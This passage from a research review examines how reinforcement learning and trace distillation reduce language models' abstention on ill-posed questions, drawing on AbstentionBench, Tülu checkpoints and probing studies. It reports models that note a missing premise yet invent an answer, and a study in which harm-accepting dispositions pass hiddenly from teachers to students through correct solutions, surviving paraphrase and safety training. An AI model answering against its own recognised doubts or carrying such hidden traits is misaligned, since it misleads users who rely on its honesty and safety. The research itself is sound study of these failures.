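Mixed training raised abstention in the three larger models by far more than the loss it was meant to repair. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of UMWP before any RL and on 85% after the mixed training. Both kinds of run used the same algorithm and number of steps, so RL doesn't suppress abstention by itself. The outcome depends on which problems the training includes and what it rewards.

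With 10% unanswerable problems in the training mix, the 1.5B model hardly changed on mathematics, most likely because RL can only reward what a model already writes. The run included about 20,000 responses to unanswerable problems, so a model that writes the required phrase once in 10,000 such responses would be rewarded about twice. The 1.5B model could write the phrase, since it did so on 16% of SelfAware after plain RL, but it apparently almost never did so on mathematics problems. Its average abstention rate across the three sets rose to about 90% when 30% of the training problems were unanswerable, and to about 95% when 50% were.

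Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, had the same problem with Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, a small IBM model that almost never abstained on competition mathematics. RL didn't change that, even though their reward ranked an abstention above a wrong answer. They attribute this to insufficient exploration. When they fine-tuned the model before RL on data in which 30% of the answers were "I don't know", it abstained on 39% of problems after RL.

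The other mixing ratios suggest a threshold between 1% and 10% for the larger models. A 1% mix did little more than plain RL. Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 80% abstention with a 10% mix and levelled off at about 95% with a 30% or 50% mix. The two instruct models learned fastest, often within 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150. Prior instruction training may have made the phrase easier for them to produce.

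The 10% mix reduced accuracy only slightly on most tests. On GSM8K, the grade-school problems that Fan and colleagues adapted, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85%, Llama from 83% to 79% and Qwen2.5-7B from 90% to 88%. On MATH-500, which contains competition problems, Llama fell 3 points and the Qwen models did not fall. The largest drops, up to 10 points, were on AMC23, which has only 40 problems, although Song and colleagues averaged eight runs. The 1.5B model fell 10 points, but excessive caution is an unlikely cause because it had barely begun to abstain on mathematics.

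Accuracy fell further for two of the models when half the problems were replaced. The average dropped from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53%. Some of that loss may come from errors in SUM. At o3-mini's error rate, a 50% mix includes about 2,600 flawed problems, and on any that still have an answer, the model earns a higher reward for "I don't know." than for the correct solution.

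The study lacks a control for the near-perfect SelfAware rates. None of its five answerable test sets consists of factual questions, so they would not expose a model that scored 100% on SelfAware by declining every factual question. Wei and colleagues found an extreme case of excessive abstention. They fine-tuned a model to say "I don't know" to factual questions beyond its knowledge, and it then abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K. Before the fine-tuning, the model had solved 83% of those problems.

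### How firm the measured loss is

The low starting abstention rates leave little room to measure a loss. A model that abstains on 5% of questions can lose at most 5 percentage points. Two of the four models were base models, which may never have learned to abstain. The best evidence is therefore the fall from 30% to 8% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Sampling error can't explain a fall that large on 600 questions, but the result comes from one model on one test set.

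The scoring probably lowered the starting rates further. A response counted as an abstention only if its answer box contained the exact string "I don't know." A model that wrote "cannot be determined", or asked for the missing length of the race, scored the same as one that made up a number. Fan and colleagues' judge counted a larger Qwen chat model as abstaining on nearly all of their mismatched word problems, though differences in the questions and model sizes may explain part of that gap. Exact matching also can't distinguish a model that stopped abstaining from one that began abstaining in other words. The Tülu 3 checkpoints, covered in the next section, allow a comparison before and after RL that uses a judge instead of exact matching.

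The reported results are also inconsistent in places. Song and colleagues describe learning curves in which Llama, trained without SUM problems, abstains 20 to 25% of the time on average, but their table of final results lists 0 or 1% on all three sets. The higher figure may come from an earlier point in training, but they don't explain the difference.

More important for comparing the two routes, no model in the study learned from a teacher's traces. The experiment shows that RL can reduce abstention without distillation, but not whether distillation from the same starting models, on the same problems, would have caused a larger or smaller loss. Song and colleagues also didn't fine-tune any model on DeepScaleR's reference solutions, so some of the loss could come from training only on answerable problems, whatever the method.

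### The same test on factual questions

Wei and colleagues come closest to an independent replication, and they included a supervised comparison. They trained two instruct models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and used a language model to grade the answers. Most of the questions are well-posed, so a model should abstain when it doesn't know the answer, which is a different skill from noticing that no answer exists. The table gives the percentage of CRAG questions on which each model abstained when it had no retrieved documents, calculated by subtracting the percentages of correct and wrong answers from 100.

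| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 15.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reference answers | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRPO, correct answers rewarded | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GRPO, abstention ranked above errors | 66.4 | 45.0 |

The reward in the third row was −1 for both errors and abstentions, whereas Song and colleagues gave 0 for both. GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group, so the advantages are the same. The loss of abstention also appeared on three other sets of factual questions that the models hadn't trained on. Llama's abstention rate fell from 24.8% to 0 on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps of reasoning.

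Supervised fine-tuning removed abstention as thoroughly as RL did, from the same starting models and on the same questions. The models learned from reference answers rather than a teacher's reasoning, so this was not trace distillation. The result still shows that imitating text that always answers can remove abstention without any reward. Both methods left abstention near zero, so this comparison doesn't show which has the stronger effect.

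RL seems to leave more of the underlying information intact than these rates suggest. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with GRPO for accuracy alone, again on factual questions. The models' own confidence signals, such as the probability they assigned to an answer, often became less reliable. But a small classifier fitted afterwards to the trained model's internal activations could still tell right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as before. Zhang and colleagues didn't test ill-posed questions, but the same result there would fit Fan and colleagues' traces, in which models noted a problem and answered anyway.

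### RL runs that left abstention alone or raised it

The threshold formula predicts that abstention will fall, hold steady or rise depending on where the reward for abstaining sits between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Jha and colleagues trained two small models on four-option medical exam questions with an added "I don't know" option, changing the reward for abstaining from run to run. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The second column below gives the accuracy above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, according to the formula. The last two columns give abstention rates after RL, in percent.

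| Reward for abstaining | Break-even accuracy (%) | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 78 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 100 | 41 |

Before RL, Granite abstained on 6.6% of questions and Qwen on 7.3%. When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, both models stopped abstaining. At that reward, the break-even accuracy equals chance on four options, so a blind guess earns as much on average as an abstention. At −0.25, the rates barely changed. At 0, the break-even accuracy is 50%. Granite, which had answered 46.8% of the questions correctly without the option to abstain, began to abstain on most questions. Qwen, which had answered 67.5% correctly, kept answering most of them. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the pattern follows the formula closely.

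Gu and colleagues likewise raised abstention with GRPO by including missing-premise questions in the training data, and *Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards the model for explaining what is missing. These runs show that RL can teach abstention, which doesn't contradict the findings of Song and colleagues, whose plain runs rewarded only correct answers.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which applied GRPO to ordinary GSM8K problems, is a better candidate for a counterexample. "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer received a small penalty. A model that had abstained on 2% of held-out problems before RL abstained on 1% or 3% after 100 steps, depending on the run. But the problems were solvable and the starting rate was only 2%, so a drop in abstention would have been hard to detect. Abstention rose when the penalty was large enough that guessing earned less on average than abstaining. At four times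 that threshold, the model abstained even on problems it had always solved before.

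## Two distilled models and one reinforcement-learning stage on AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues report that reasoning fine-tuning lowers abstention by 24% on average. The figure comes from comparing two models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, each with the instruct model it started from. Both learned from a teacher's traces and neither went through RL of its own, so the 24% measures the effect of trace distillation. The paper also tests the Tülu 3 checkpoints with the same questions and judge, which allows a rough comparison of the effects of distillation and RL.

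### What the 24% counts

The averages in the paper's appendix fit a fall of 24 percentage points, not a relative fall of 24%. The table gives abstention rates in percent, averaged over all datasets.

| Starting model and distilled model | Before | After | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 66 | 46 | 20 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1.1-32B | 71 | 43 | 28 | 39% |
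| Mean of the two | 68.5 | 44.5 | 24 | 35% |

The two models lost about a third of their abstentions. Their accuracy on answerable questions rose over the same training, from 78% to 81% for the Llama model and from 75% to 80% for the Qwen model. Of the 20 models in the study, R1-Distill had the highest accuracy, and s1.1 tied with an 8B Tülu checkpoint for the lowest abstention rate.

The average covers more than ill-posed questions. Kirichenko and colleagues searched 82 candidate datasets for ones in which abstention is sometimes the right response, and sorted those they kept into six kinds of question:

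- underspecified context, where the supporting text lacks a needed detail
- underspecified intent, such as a question about when "we" last missed a basketball tournament
- false premise
- answer unknown, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics
- stale, where the answer has changed since the model's training
- subjective

The appendix splits the 20 datasets into 30 sets of questions. Twelve test underspecified context and four test false premises. Many of the others contain well-formed questions that nobody can answer yet, or that a model can't answer without recent news. The 24-point fall therefore describes abstention in general, and the fall on missing-premise questions alone could be larger or smaller.

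Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that a misspecified reward biases models towards definite and confident responses. Neither distilled model was trained with a reward, so this could explain their results only if the teacher's traces passed on the bias. Both models learned from DeepSeek-R1 or its precursor, so the 24-point drop doesn't show what traces from a different teacher would do. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 66% of questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

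### Mathematics and science with the context removed

Four of the datasets cover the subjects that reasoning training targets. The team made three of them from GSM8K, the mathematics parts of MMLU (a multiple-choice exam collection) and GPQA-Diamond (a set of difficult science questions). They chose problems with context before the final question, kept the originals as answerable controls, and added a copy of each with all the context deleted. The fourth dataset is UMWP, a set of word problems that Song and colleagues also used.

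Missing information should be easier to notice when everything before the question is deleted than when only a single condition is, as in Fan and colleagues' work. One of the resulting questions is how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground, with no ladder length or other speed given. Another reads, in full, "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?" On the GSM8K version, o1 abstained on 95% of questions, against 55.7% on Fan and colleagues' GSM8K set, and even Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 91%. Some of that gap may come from the more generous judge.

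Multiple-choice options seem to make abstaining harder. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained on 70% of the MMLU mathematics questions and 53% of the GPQA questions, both of which come with four options. A model can try to work backwards from the options, as s1.1 did with the ladder question.

R1-Distill abstained markedly less than Llama 3.3 on all four sets. Its accuracy was clearly higher on GPQA and slightly higher on MMLU mathematics, but slightly lower on GSM8K and UMWP, where Llama 3.3 was already above 97%. The s1.1 model also abstained far less than Qwen2.5 on these subjects, but it answered more of the solvable questions correctly.

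### Longer traces and a forced ending

The team then varied how much s1.1 could write before answering by interrupting its trace after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and inserting the marker that begins the final answer. With more tokens, accuracy on the solvable questions rose, while abstention fell on UMWP and did not improve on GSM8K. R1-Distill showed a similar pattern on GPQA and MMLU mathematics. On GSM8K and UMWP, it often stopped on its own before 512 tokens, so the larger limits had little effect.

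Because the weights stay the same throughout, this experiment can't show whether distillation or RL caused the loss of abstention, but it suggests that some of the loss happens while the model writes. Fan and colleagues found that doubts about the question usually appear in the first few paragraphs, so an early interruption may stop the model while it is still mainly discussing the missing premise. After several thousand tokens, it may have found a number to give as an answer.

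The pattern was less regular for o1. OpenAI lets users choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, and o1 abstained on 63%, 78% and 60% of the GPQA questions at those settings. On GSM8K and MMLU mathematics, its abstention rate varied by no more than 3 percentage points across the three settings.

The test procedure may have inflated the measured loss. In all the main tests, the distilled models had up to about 4,000 tokens for the trace, after which the software made them begin a final answer. For s1.1, it also inserted the words "Final Answer:", so the reply had to continue from a phrase that introduces an answer. The instruct models replied freely. Kirichenko and colleagues don't report testing Qwen2.5 with the same words inserted, or s1.1 without them, so the size of any effect is unknown.

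The ladder question shows how this can matter. Early in its trace, s1.1 wrote that the problem didn't give the ladder's length and that the user might have forgotten it. It then tried lengths of 5 metres, 3√2 metres and 6 metres. The trace breaks off partway through a test of one of the options, apparently at the token limit. After the inserted words, s1.1 answered 6√2, option B, which it had not settled on in the trace.

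The judge found more abstentions when it also read the reasoning traces, which suggests that the models expressed doubts there that they left out of their final answers. A system prompt that told models to say "I don't know" when evidence was insufficient, and to question flawed requests, raised abstention in both the distilled and the ordinary models without much loss of precision. The distilled models could evidently still abstain to some extent when told to.

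### Awareness in models that still answer

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues looked for that awareness more directly. They gave three R1-Distill models and two Qwen3 models 1,000 problems from SUM, Song and colleagues' unanswerable mathematics dataset. The prompt told the models to make no extra assumptions and to answer any unsolvable problem with "I don't know." and a reason. Each response could run to 10,000 tokens, with no forced ending. The table gives the outcomes in percent.

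| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | Never finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.9 | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.4 | 23.5 | 54.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35.0 | 27.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2 | 18.6 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.5 | 17.0 | 30.6 |

For every model, unfinished responses outnumbered invented answers. Many of the unfinished responses restated the same difficulty until the tokens ran out, which Liu and colleagues call cognitive fixation. On the easier UMWP problems, however, R1-Distill-Llama-8B invented an answer 53.3% of the time and failed to finish 16.0% of the time. Two studies could therefore report the same abstention rate for a model that guesses and one that never reaches a conclusion.

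To find out what the models had recognized before they failed, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed traces at many points, such as each occurrence of "wait", and asked for an immediate answer. Depending on the model, 53% to 85% of the unfinished traces produced a correct abstention at one or more of these points, as did 19% to 47% of those that ended in an invented answer.

Abstaining once among many interruptions is an easy criterion to meet. Averaged over all the interruptions, the models said "I don't know" only 6% to 37% of the time in traces that ended in an invented answer, compared with 70% to 87% in traces that ended in abstention. When they did produce the phrase, they also assigned it a lower probability in the first group of traces than in the second. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognize the flaw but lack the confidence to act on it. The results would also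 fit models that were undecided and leaned towards answering.

At the same points, the team asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The models explained correctly for at least 81% of the failed problems, and most did so for well above 90%. But the question told them that something was wrong, so a model that hadn't noticed a missing condition could have found it only then. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models can diagnose the flaw than that they had already noticed it.

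The internal evidence avoids that problem. For each layer of a model, Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the layer's activations x and estimates the probability that the problem is unanswerable:

$$p_\theta(x) = \sigma(\langle \theta, x \rangle)$$

Here θ is a learned list of weights and σ is again the logistic function. The team trained the probe on data from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. For a new problem, they averaged the probe's estimates over all the tokens written so far. Accuracy rose steadily as the trace went on and passed 80% by the end for most models.

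By the end of a trace, the model has often written that a condition is missing, and the activations will reflect those words. The probe may therefore detect only doubts the model has already stated, rather than any further knowledge. It may also detect signs of how o3-mini rewrote the problems. Even so, in many cases where the model went on to guess, the information was available to it while it was working.

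Liu and colleagues then used the probe to trigger an intervention. When the probe flagged a problem as unanswerable, the software inserted a warning that information might be missing, told the model to say "I don't know" if its reasoning depended on anything unspecified, and ended the reasoning trace. On a manually checked SUM test set, abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 21.1% to 73.9% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by 1 and 2.5 points, respectively. The intervention changed no weights, so the distilled models had kept much of what they needed to abstain.

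In one variant of this experiment, the software closed the trace early without the warning. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B left fewer responses unfinished, but the share of invented answers rose from 25.0% to 35.2%, and abstentions rose by about 22 points. Forcing a conclusion thus turns some unfinished traces into guesses and others into abstentions. The 4,000-token limit in *AbstentionBench* may have done the same to s1.1 and R1-Distill, and the mix of guesses and abstentions would affect their scores.

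Liu and colleagues didn't test the models that their five reasoning models started from, so their results show a gap between recognizing a flaw and abstaining, but not how much of it distillation caused. Qwen3 abstained more than R1-Distill at similar sizes, but the two families differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the training method.

### Tülu 3 before and after RL

The Tülu 3 checkpoints do show what each training stage changed. The preference stage used direct preference optimisation, and the RL stage used PPO on mathematics problems and on instructions where a program can check whether the model complied. The table gives abstention rates and accuracy as percentages, again averaged over *AbstentionBench*.

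| Checkpoint | 8B abstention | 8B accuracy | 70B abstention | 70B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44 | 42 | 49 | 50 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43 | 65 | 57 | 70 |
| After preference optimisation | 53 | 74 | 67 | 79 |
| After RL | 51 | 75 | 66 | 79 |

RL lowered abstention by 2 points at 8B and 1 point at 70B. Kirichenko and colleagues call this a surprising degradation and used it to motivate their tests of the distilled models, but the effect is small. Because the rates are rounded to whole points, the true fall at 70B could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 2 points. The direction agrees with Song and colleagues' results and with the reward argument, but a fall this small could easily depend on the prompt or the random seed.

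Supervised fine-tuning had a larger effect on questions with underspecified contexts, which matter most here. At 8B, abstention on these questions dropped sharply but tended to rise on most other kinds, so the average barely changed. At 70B the pattern was similar, but the average rose by 8 points. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few prompts with missing context.

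Tülu's supervised data consist of ordinary requests and direct responses, without the long reasoning traces used to train s1.1 and R1-Distill. Supervised training can therefore reduce abstention on missing information without long traces. This is consistent with the results of Wei and colleagues, whose models stopped abstaining on factual questions after fine-tuning on reference answers.

The base model's score is an unreliable starting point for this comparison, though. When a question lacks context, a base model may ramble, change the subject or list more questions, and the judge could count some of that as abstention. If so, part of the drop at the supervised stage came from the model learning to give a clear reply at all. The comparison across the RL stage doesn't have this problem, because both checkpoints can hold a conversation.

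Tülu's training data also include the training portion of CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with. *AbstentionBench* takes seven of its 30 sets from CoCoNot's test questions, so some of the gains on false premises and unknown answers may reflect practice on similar questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta built on the same base model with its own data, abstained on 66% of questions, 15 points more than the finished 8B Tülu. Its training also combined supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, so much of the difference is probably due to the content of the data.

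### Twenty points against one

The two 70B Llama models allow the closest comparison of distillation with RL. Both were tested on the same questions with the same judge. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct abstained on 66% of questions before distillation, which lowered the rate by 20 points. The 70B Tülu model abstained on 67% after preference optimisation, and RL then lowered the rate by 1 point. If the two training runs were equally intensive, this would be strong evidence that distillation reduces abstention more than RL does.

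The Tülu RL stage almost certainly changed its model much less than distillation changed Llama 3.3. It left average accuracy unchanged at 70B and raised it by one point at 8B. It was a finishing step on a model that already followed instructions well, and the resulting model still writes fairly short traces. The distilled Llama 3.3, by contrast, reasons at length before every answer. An RL run that changes a model so little would be unlikely to remove much abstention, whatever it rewarded. The much larger loss in Song and colleagues' Qwen instruct model shows that RL can reduce abstention by far more than 2 points.

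The test procedure also probably put the distilled models at a disadvantage, because only they had a separate reasoning phase that the software could cut short. Distillation from R1 appears to have greatly reduced abstention in these two models, while Tülu's RL stage appears to have reduced it very little, but these results don't establish the typical effect of either method.

The supervised stages are also hard to compare, because they differed in both data and starting model. Tülu's supervised fine-tuning raised average abstention at 70B, while trace distillation greatly reduced it, even though both minimise the same loss. Tülu's stage began with a base model, which had little tendency to abstain, so there was little abstention to lose. R1-Distill and s1.1 began with models that abstained on about two thirds of the questions.

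### Stage by stage in newer open pipelines

Newer open models also come with checkpoints from each stage, but the nearest comparable measurement is of a different skill. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested the supervised, preference and final checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B on 1,000 short, answerable factual questions. The prompt stated a scoring rule of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t.

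With t at 0.75, the three Tülu checkpoints abstained on 5% to 6% of the questions, and the three OLMo 3 checkpoints abstained on 48% to 70%. This gap between the two families was much larger than any difference between Tülu's stages. When forced to answer, the 12 checkpoints were right on 35% to 61% of questions, so the Tülu models should have abstained far more often.

Moon's main comparison of stages covers supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, but not RL. On a separate multiple-choice test, the models' overconfidence, measured as the average probability they gave to their chosen option minus their accuracy, rose by 9.3 points after preference optimisation, while accuracy hardly changed. Yet the same stage raised Tülu's abstention on *AbstentionBench* by 10 points. Greater confidence in an answer evidently doesn't rule out more abstention on ill-posed questions, so a calibration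 test can't replace a test that includes them.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than the training stage in most of Moon's results. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. A line that only asked for a brief reply lowered it to 9%. This drop gives some support to the concern about s1.1's inserted "Final Answer:", which also pushes the model towards a short, direct reply. Tülu's 1- and 2-point falls after RL are small by comparison.

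The scoring method can matter just as much for models trained mainly by RL. Moon also tested RL-Zero General, an OLMo 3 variant made by applying RL directly to a base model. A language-model judge counted 20% of its replies as abstentions, but a rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence counted only 1%. This gap adds to the doubts about Song and colleagues' exact-match scoring.

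## Do students copy their teacher's guessing?

The distilled models' loss of abstention on *AbstentionBench* could come from copying their teacher's guessing or from the fine-tuning itself. An experimenter could test for copying by changing how often the teacher abstains, keeping the questions and the student fixed, and checking whether the student's abstention rate changes too.

Let a(M) be the abstention rate of model M on a fixed set of ill-posed questions. Take two teachers, T₁ and T₂, that differ only in how readily they abstain. Fine-tune two copies of one starting model, S₀, on the teachers' responses to the same training questions, which gives students S₁ and S₂. The share of the teachers' difference that reaches the students is

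$$\tau = \frac{a(S_1)-a(S_2)}{a(T_1)-a(T_2)}.$$

τ is 1 if the students reproduce the whole difference between their teachers, and 0 if how often a teacher abstains has no effect on its student. Suppose the teachers abstain on 60% and 10% of the questions and their students on 35% and 20%. Then τ is 15/50, or 0.3. If S₀ abstained on 50%, both students lost abstention, even the one whose teacher abstained more than S₀ did. Copying and damage from fine-tuning can therefore occur together, so evidence for one isn't evidence against the other.

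### Fifty responses to undefined formulas

In the closest direct test, a small experiment, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on fifty responses that R1 had written to their Formula questions. They then tested it on the ill-posed and solvable versions of their GSM8K problems. The student abstained less than before and wrote much longer responses to both versions. It also wrote more for ill-posed problems than for solvable ones, which the original model had not done.

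R1 had abstained on 6% of the Formula questions, or 3 of the 50. If the team trained on the responses it had already scored, 47 of the 50 examples ended with an answer to an unanswerable question. At R1's average response length on these questions, the training set came to about 240,000 tokens, most of them deliberation. The test questions were word problems, so the student must have learned something more general than how to answer Formula questions.

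The experiment has no control group trained on responses from a teacher that abstains, so the loss of abstention could come from R1's guessed answers, its long and hesitant style, or fine-tuning on any fifty texts of that length. Gemma-2-27B abstained on most of the same formulas, but its responses averaged only 204 tokens, so using it as the second teacher would change the style as well as whether the teacher guesses. A cleaner control would keep R1's traces and replace only the guessed answers with statements that the value can't be determined.

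The format of training responses can change a model's choices, as Tang and Yen (2026) show in a pilot experiment in *Imprinting*. They trained one model on short responses that expressed adverse personality traits, and another on responses in the same format about unrelated subjects. They then gave both models workplace scenarios and asked them to choose between a harmful option and a safe one. The untrained model chose the harmful option 47.4% of the time, the model trained on adverse traits 73.7%, and the model trained on neutral content 65.3%. Training on neutral content therefore produced about two thirds of the shift seen with adverse traits. The format of R1's responses could similarly account for part of the drop in abstention.

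The fifty questions also differ from an ordinary distillation corpus, which consists mostly of answerable questions. Fan and colleagues trained their student directly on guesses at ill-posed questions. Their result makes it plausible that a few dozen such examples can teach guessing, but it doesn't show whether a student would learn to guess from the same teacher's solutions to solvable problems.

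### Overconfidence in students of altered teachers

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Distillation Traps and Guards* that distillation passes on a guessing habit that the teacher learned in RL. Their evidence comes from students that failed badly after distillation from teachers the researchers had deliberately altered to cause that failure.

Their aim was to control how easily other models can learn from a teacher. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B by RL to maximise

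$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{task}} - \beta\, D(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T) + \eta\, D(\pi_\theta\|\pi_C)\big].$$

Here R_task rewards good answers, and D measures how much two models' output probabilities differ. The second term keeps the altered teacher π_θ close to the original teacher π_T. The third term uses a small model, π_C, as a stand-in for the student. Setting η to −1 moves the teacher closer to the small model, which makes the teacher easier to learn from, while setting η to +1 moves it further away.

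Both kinds of altered teacher kept their accuracy, but their students' accuracy differed widely. Gemma-3-4B answered 68.9% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly before distillation, 71.0% after distillation from the teacher altered to be easier to learn from, and 27.6% after distillation from the other.

Zhan and colleagues then examined questions that the original students had answered correctly by majority vote but the failed students got wrong. They read a sample of responses, used a language model to find similar cases, and identified three recurring problems. Some responses were fluent but factually wrong, mostly on knowledge questions. Others reached a correct intermediate answer, then rechecked it and changed it to a wrong one. Some repeated the same words over and over.

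They hypothesise that the teacher's RL caused the fluent errors, but their design gives this little support. Both kinds of altered teacher went through RL with the same task reward, and only the sign of η differed. Only one kind made its students' performance collapse, so the task reward alone can't explain the collapse. The reward could still have made both groups of students overconfident, but the team analysed failures only in the group that collapsed. The main experiments also include no teacher without RL and no measure of abstention.

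The team's evidence of overconfident guessing is a large gap between how often at least one of 16 attempts is right and how often the majority answer is right. But the students already had such a gap before distillation. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Gemma-3-4B's gap was 33.3 points before distillation and 34.3 points after the harmful distillation. On MMLU-Pro, another knowledge test, it shrank from 37.2 to 25.6 points. These figures cover whole test sets, not just the selected failures, but they are not evidence that distillation created the gap.

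The rechecking errors are evidence against simple copying. When the team gave the teachers a student's text up to the correct intermediate answer, the teachers kept that answer 89% to 95% of the time. The students had become unstable in a way their teachers were not. But these teachers were built to be hard to learn from, so the same instability may not appear in ordinary distillation.

### A disposition passed on through correct solutions

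Tang and Yen's main experiment is much closer to a test of inheritance, although it concerns a different trait. They trained two copies of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, each with a cautious ending and a riskier one. In one scenario, a change carries a 2% chance of injury. The harm-avoiding copy learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting copy learned to go ahead. During training, they pushed each copy's internal activations towards the opposite ending so that the preference would withstand some pressure. They altered Mistral-Small-3.2-24B in the same way.

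They measured the result with ManagerBench, a set of scenarios in which a model must choose between pursuing an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The original Qwen3-32B avoided the harm in 50.6% of the scenarios, the harm-avoiding copy in 56.3% and the harm-accepting copy in 24.9%. Tests of knowledge, instruction following and compliance with harmful requests showed no significant change in either copy.

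The teachers then wrote step-by-step solutions to science and mathematics questions drawn from a pool of 16,364. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of a teacher had answered correctly at least once, and took one correct response to each question from each version. The resulting training sets had the same questions and contained no harmful requests or refusals. Three smaller models with different base models learned from each set. The table gives their harm avoidance in percent. The last column gives τ for this trait, which is the difference between the students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers divided by the difference between those teachers.

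| Teachers | Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 44.3 | 0.51 |
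| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 0.22 |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 0.01 |

All nine students of the Qwen3 teachers moved from their starting rate towards their teacher's. Ministral-8B's rate rose after it learned from the harm-accepting teacher, which fits this pattern because it had started below that teacher's rate. The Mistral teachers had a weaker and less consistent effect, and Tang and Yen did not isolate the reason. Repeating the Qwen3 comparison with two more random seeds gave differences of 18.7 to 27.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 16.7 to 23.5 points for Granite, so the transfer from those teachers is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

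In one test scenario, a delivery company can halve its delivery times, but with a 5% risk of minor injuries to pedestrians. Granite chose the faster routes after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and the safe ones after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher. Both versions of the student listed much the same benefits and risks but weighed them differently. Many reasoning models fail to abstain in a similar way. They write that a premise is missing and then give an answer. If distillation can change which consideration decides a choice, it could plausibly also change whether a doubt leads to abstention.

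#### The tokens that carry the difference

Tang and Yen compared the two Qwen3 teachers' preferred next tokens at every position in the solutions to find what passed the trait to the students. The teachers disagreed at about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Excluding those positions from the training loss reduced the difference between students from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite. Excluding the same number of other positions, chosen at random, did not reliably reduce the difference.

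The effect persisted when another model paraphrased the solutions. In all nine combinations of paraphraser and student, the students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often. Reading a training set for guesses or a lack of expressed doubt might therefore not reveal an inherited habit.

The trait also transferred when the students trained on their own text. Tang and Yen had Qwen2.5-7B and Granite answer 6,943 knowledge questions, and a harm-avoiding or harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher scored each response by the probability it assigned to the text. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher ended with harm avoidance rates 7.4 and 9.1 points higher than students of the harm-accepting teacher. On-policy training therefore doesn't prevent students from inheriting a trait if the training signal comes from a teacher.

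Later safety training reduced the inherited effect but did not remove it. Tang and Yen trained students of the harm-accepting and original teachers on general safety data, using direct preference optimisation. Both groups then avoided harm more often, but students of the harm-accepting teachers still did so less often than the others, at 39.3% against 52.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.5% against 72.5% for Granite.

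#### Models that share a starting model

Tang and Yen relate this to earlier research on "subliminal learning", in which a student picks up a teacher's preferences or misaligned behaviour from data that seems unrelated to them. By their account, Cloud and colleagues (2026) found reliable transfer mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. Schrodi and colleagues (2026) traced the effect in number sequences to positions where differently biased teachers would choose different tokens, and largely stopped it by excluding those positions.

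The R1-Distill models and s1.1 started from Qwen and Llama models, not from DeepSeek's base model, so this kind of transfer should be weaker for them, though the Granite result shows that a different base model doesn't rule it out. Transfer was more likely within R1's own pipeline, where the traces came from a checkpoint with the same base model. If hidden transfer extends to guessing, R1 could have learned to guess from those traces before its final round of RL.

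### Shifts that copying can't explain

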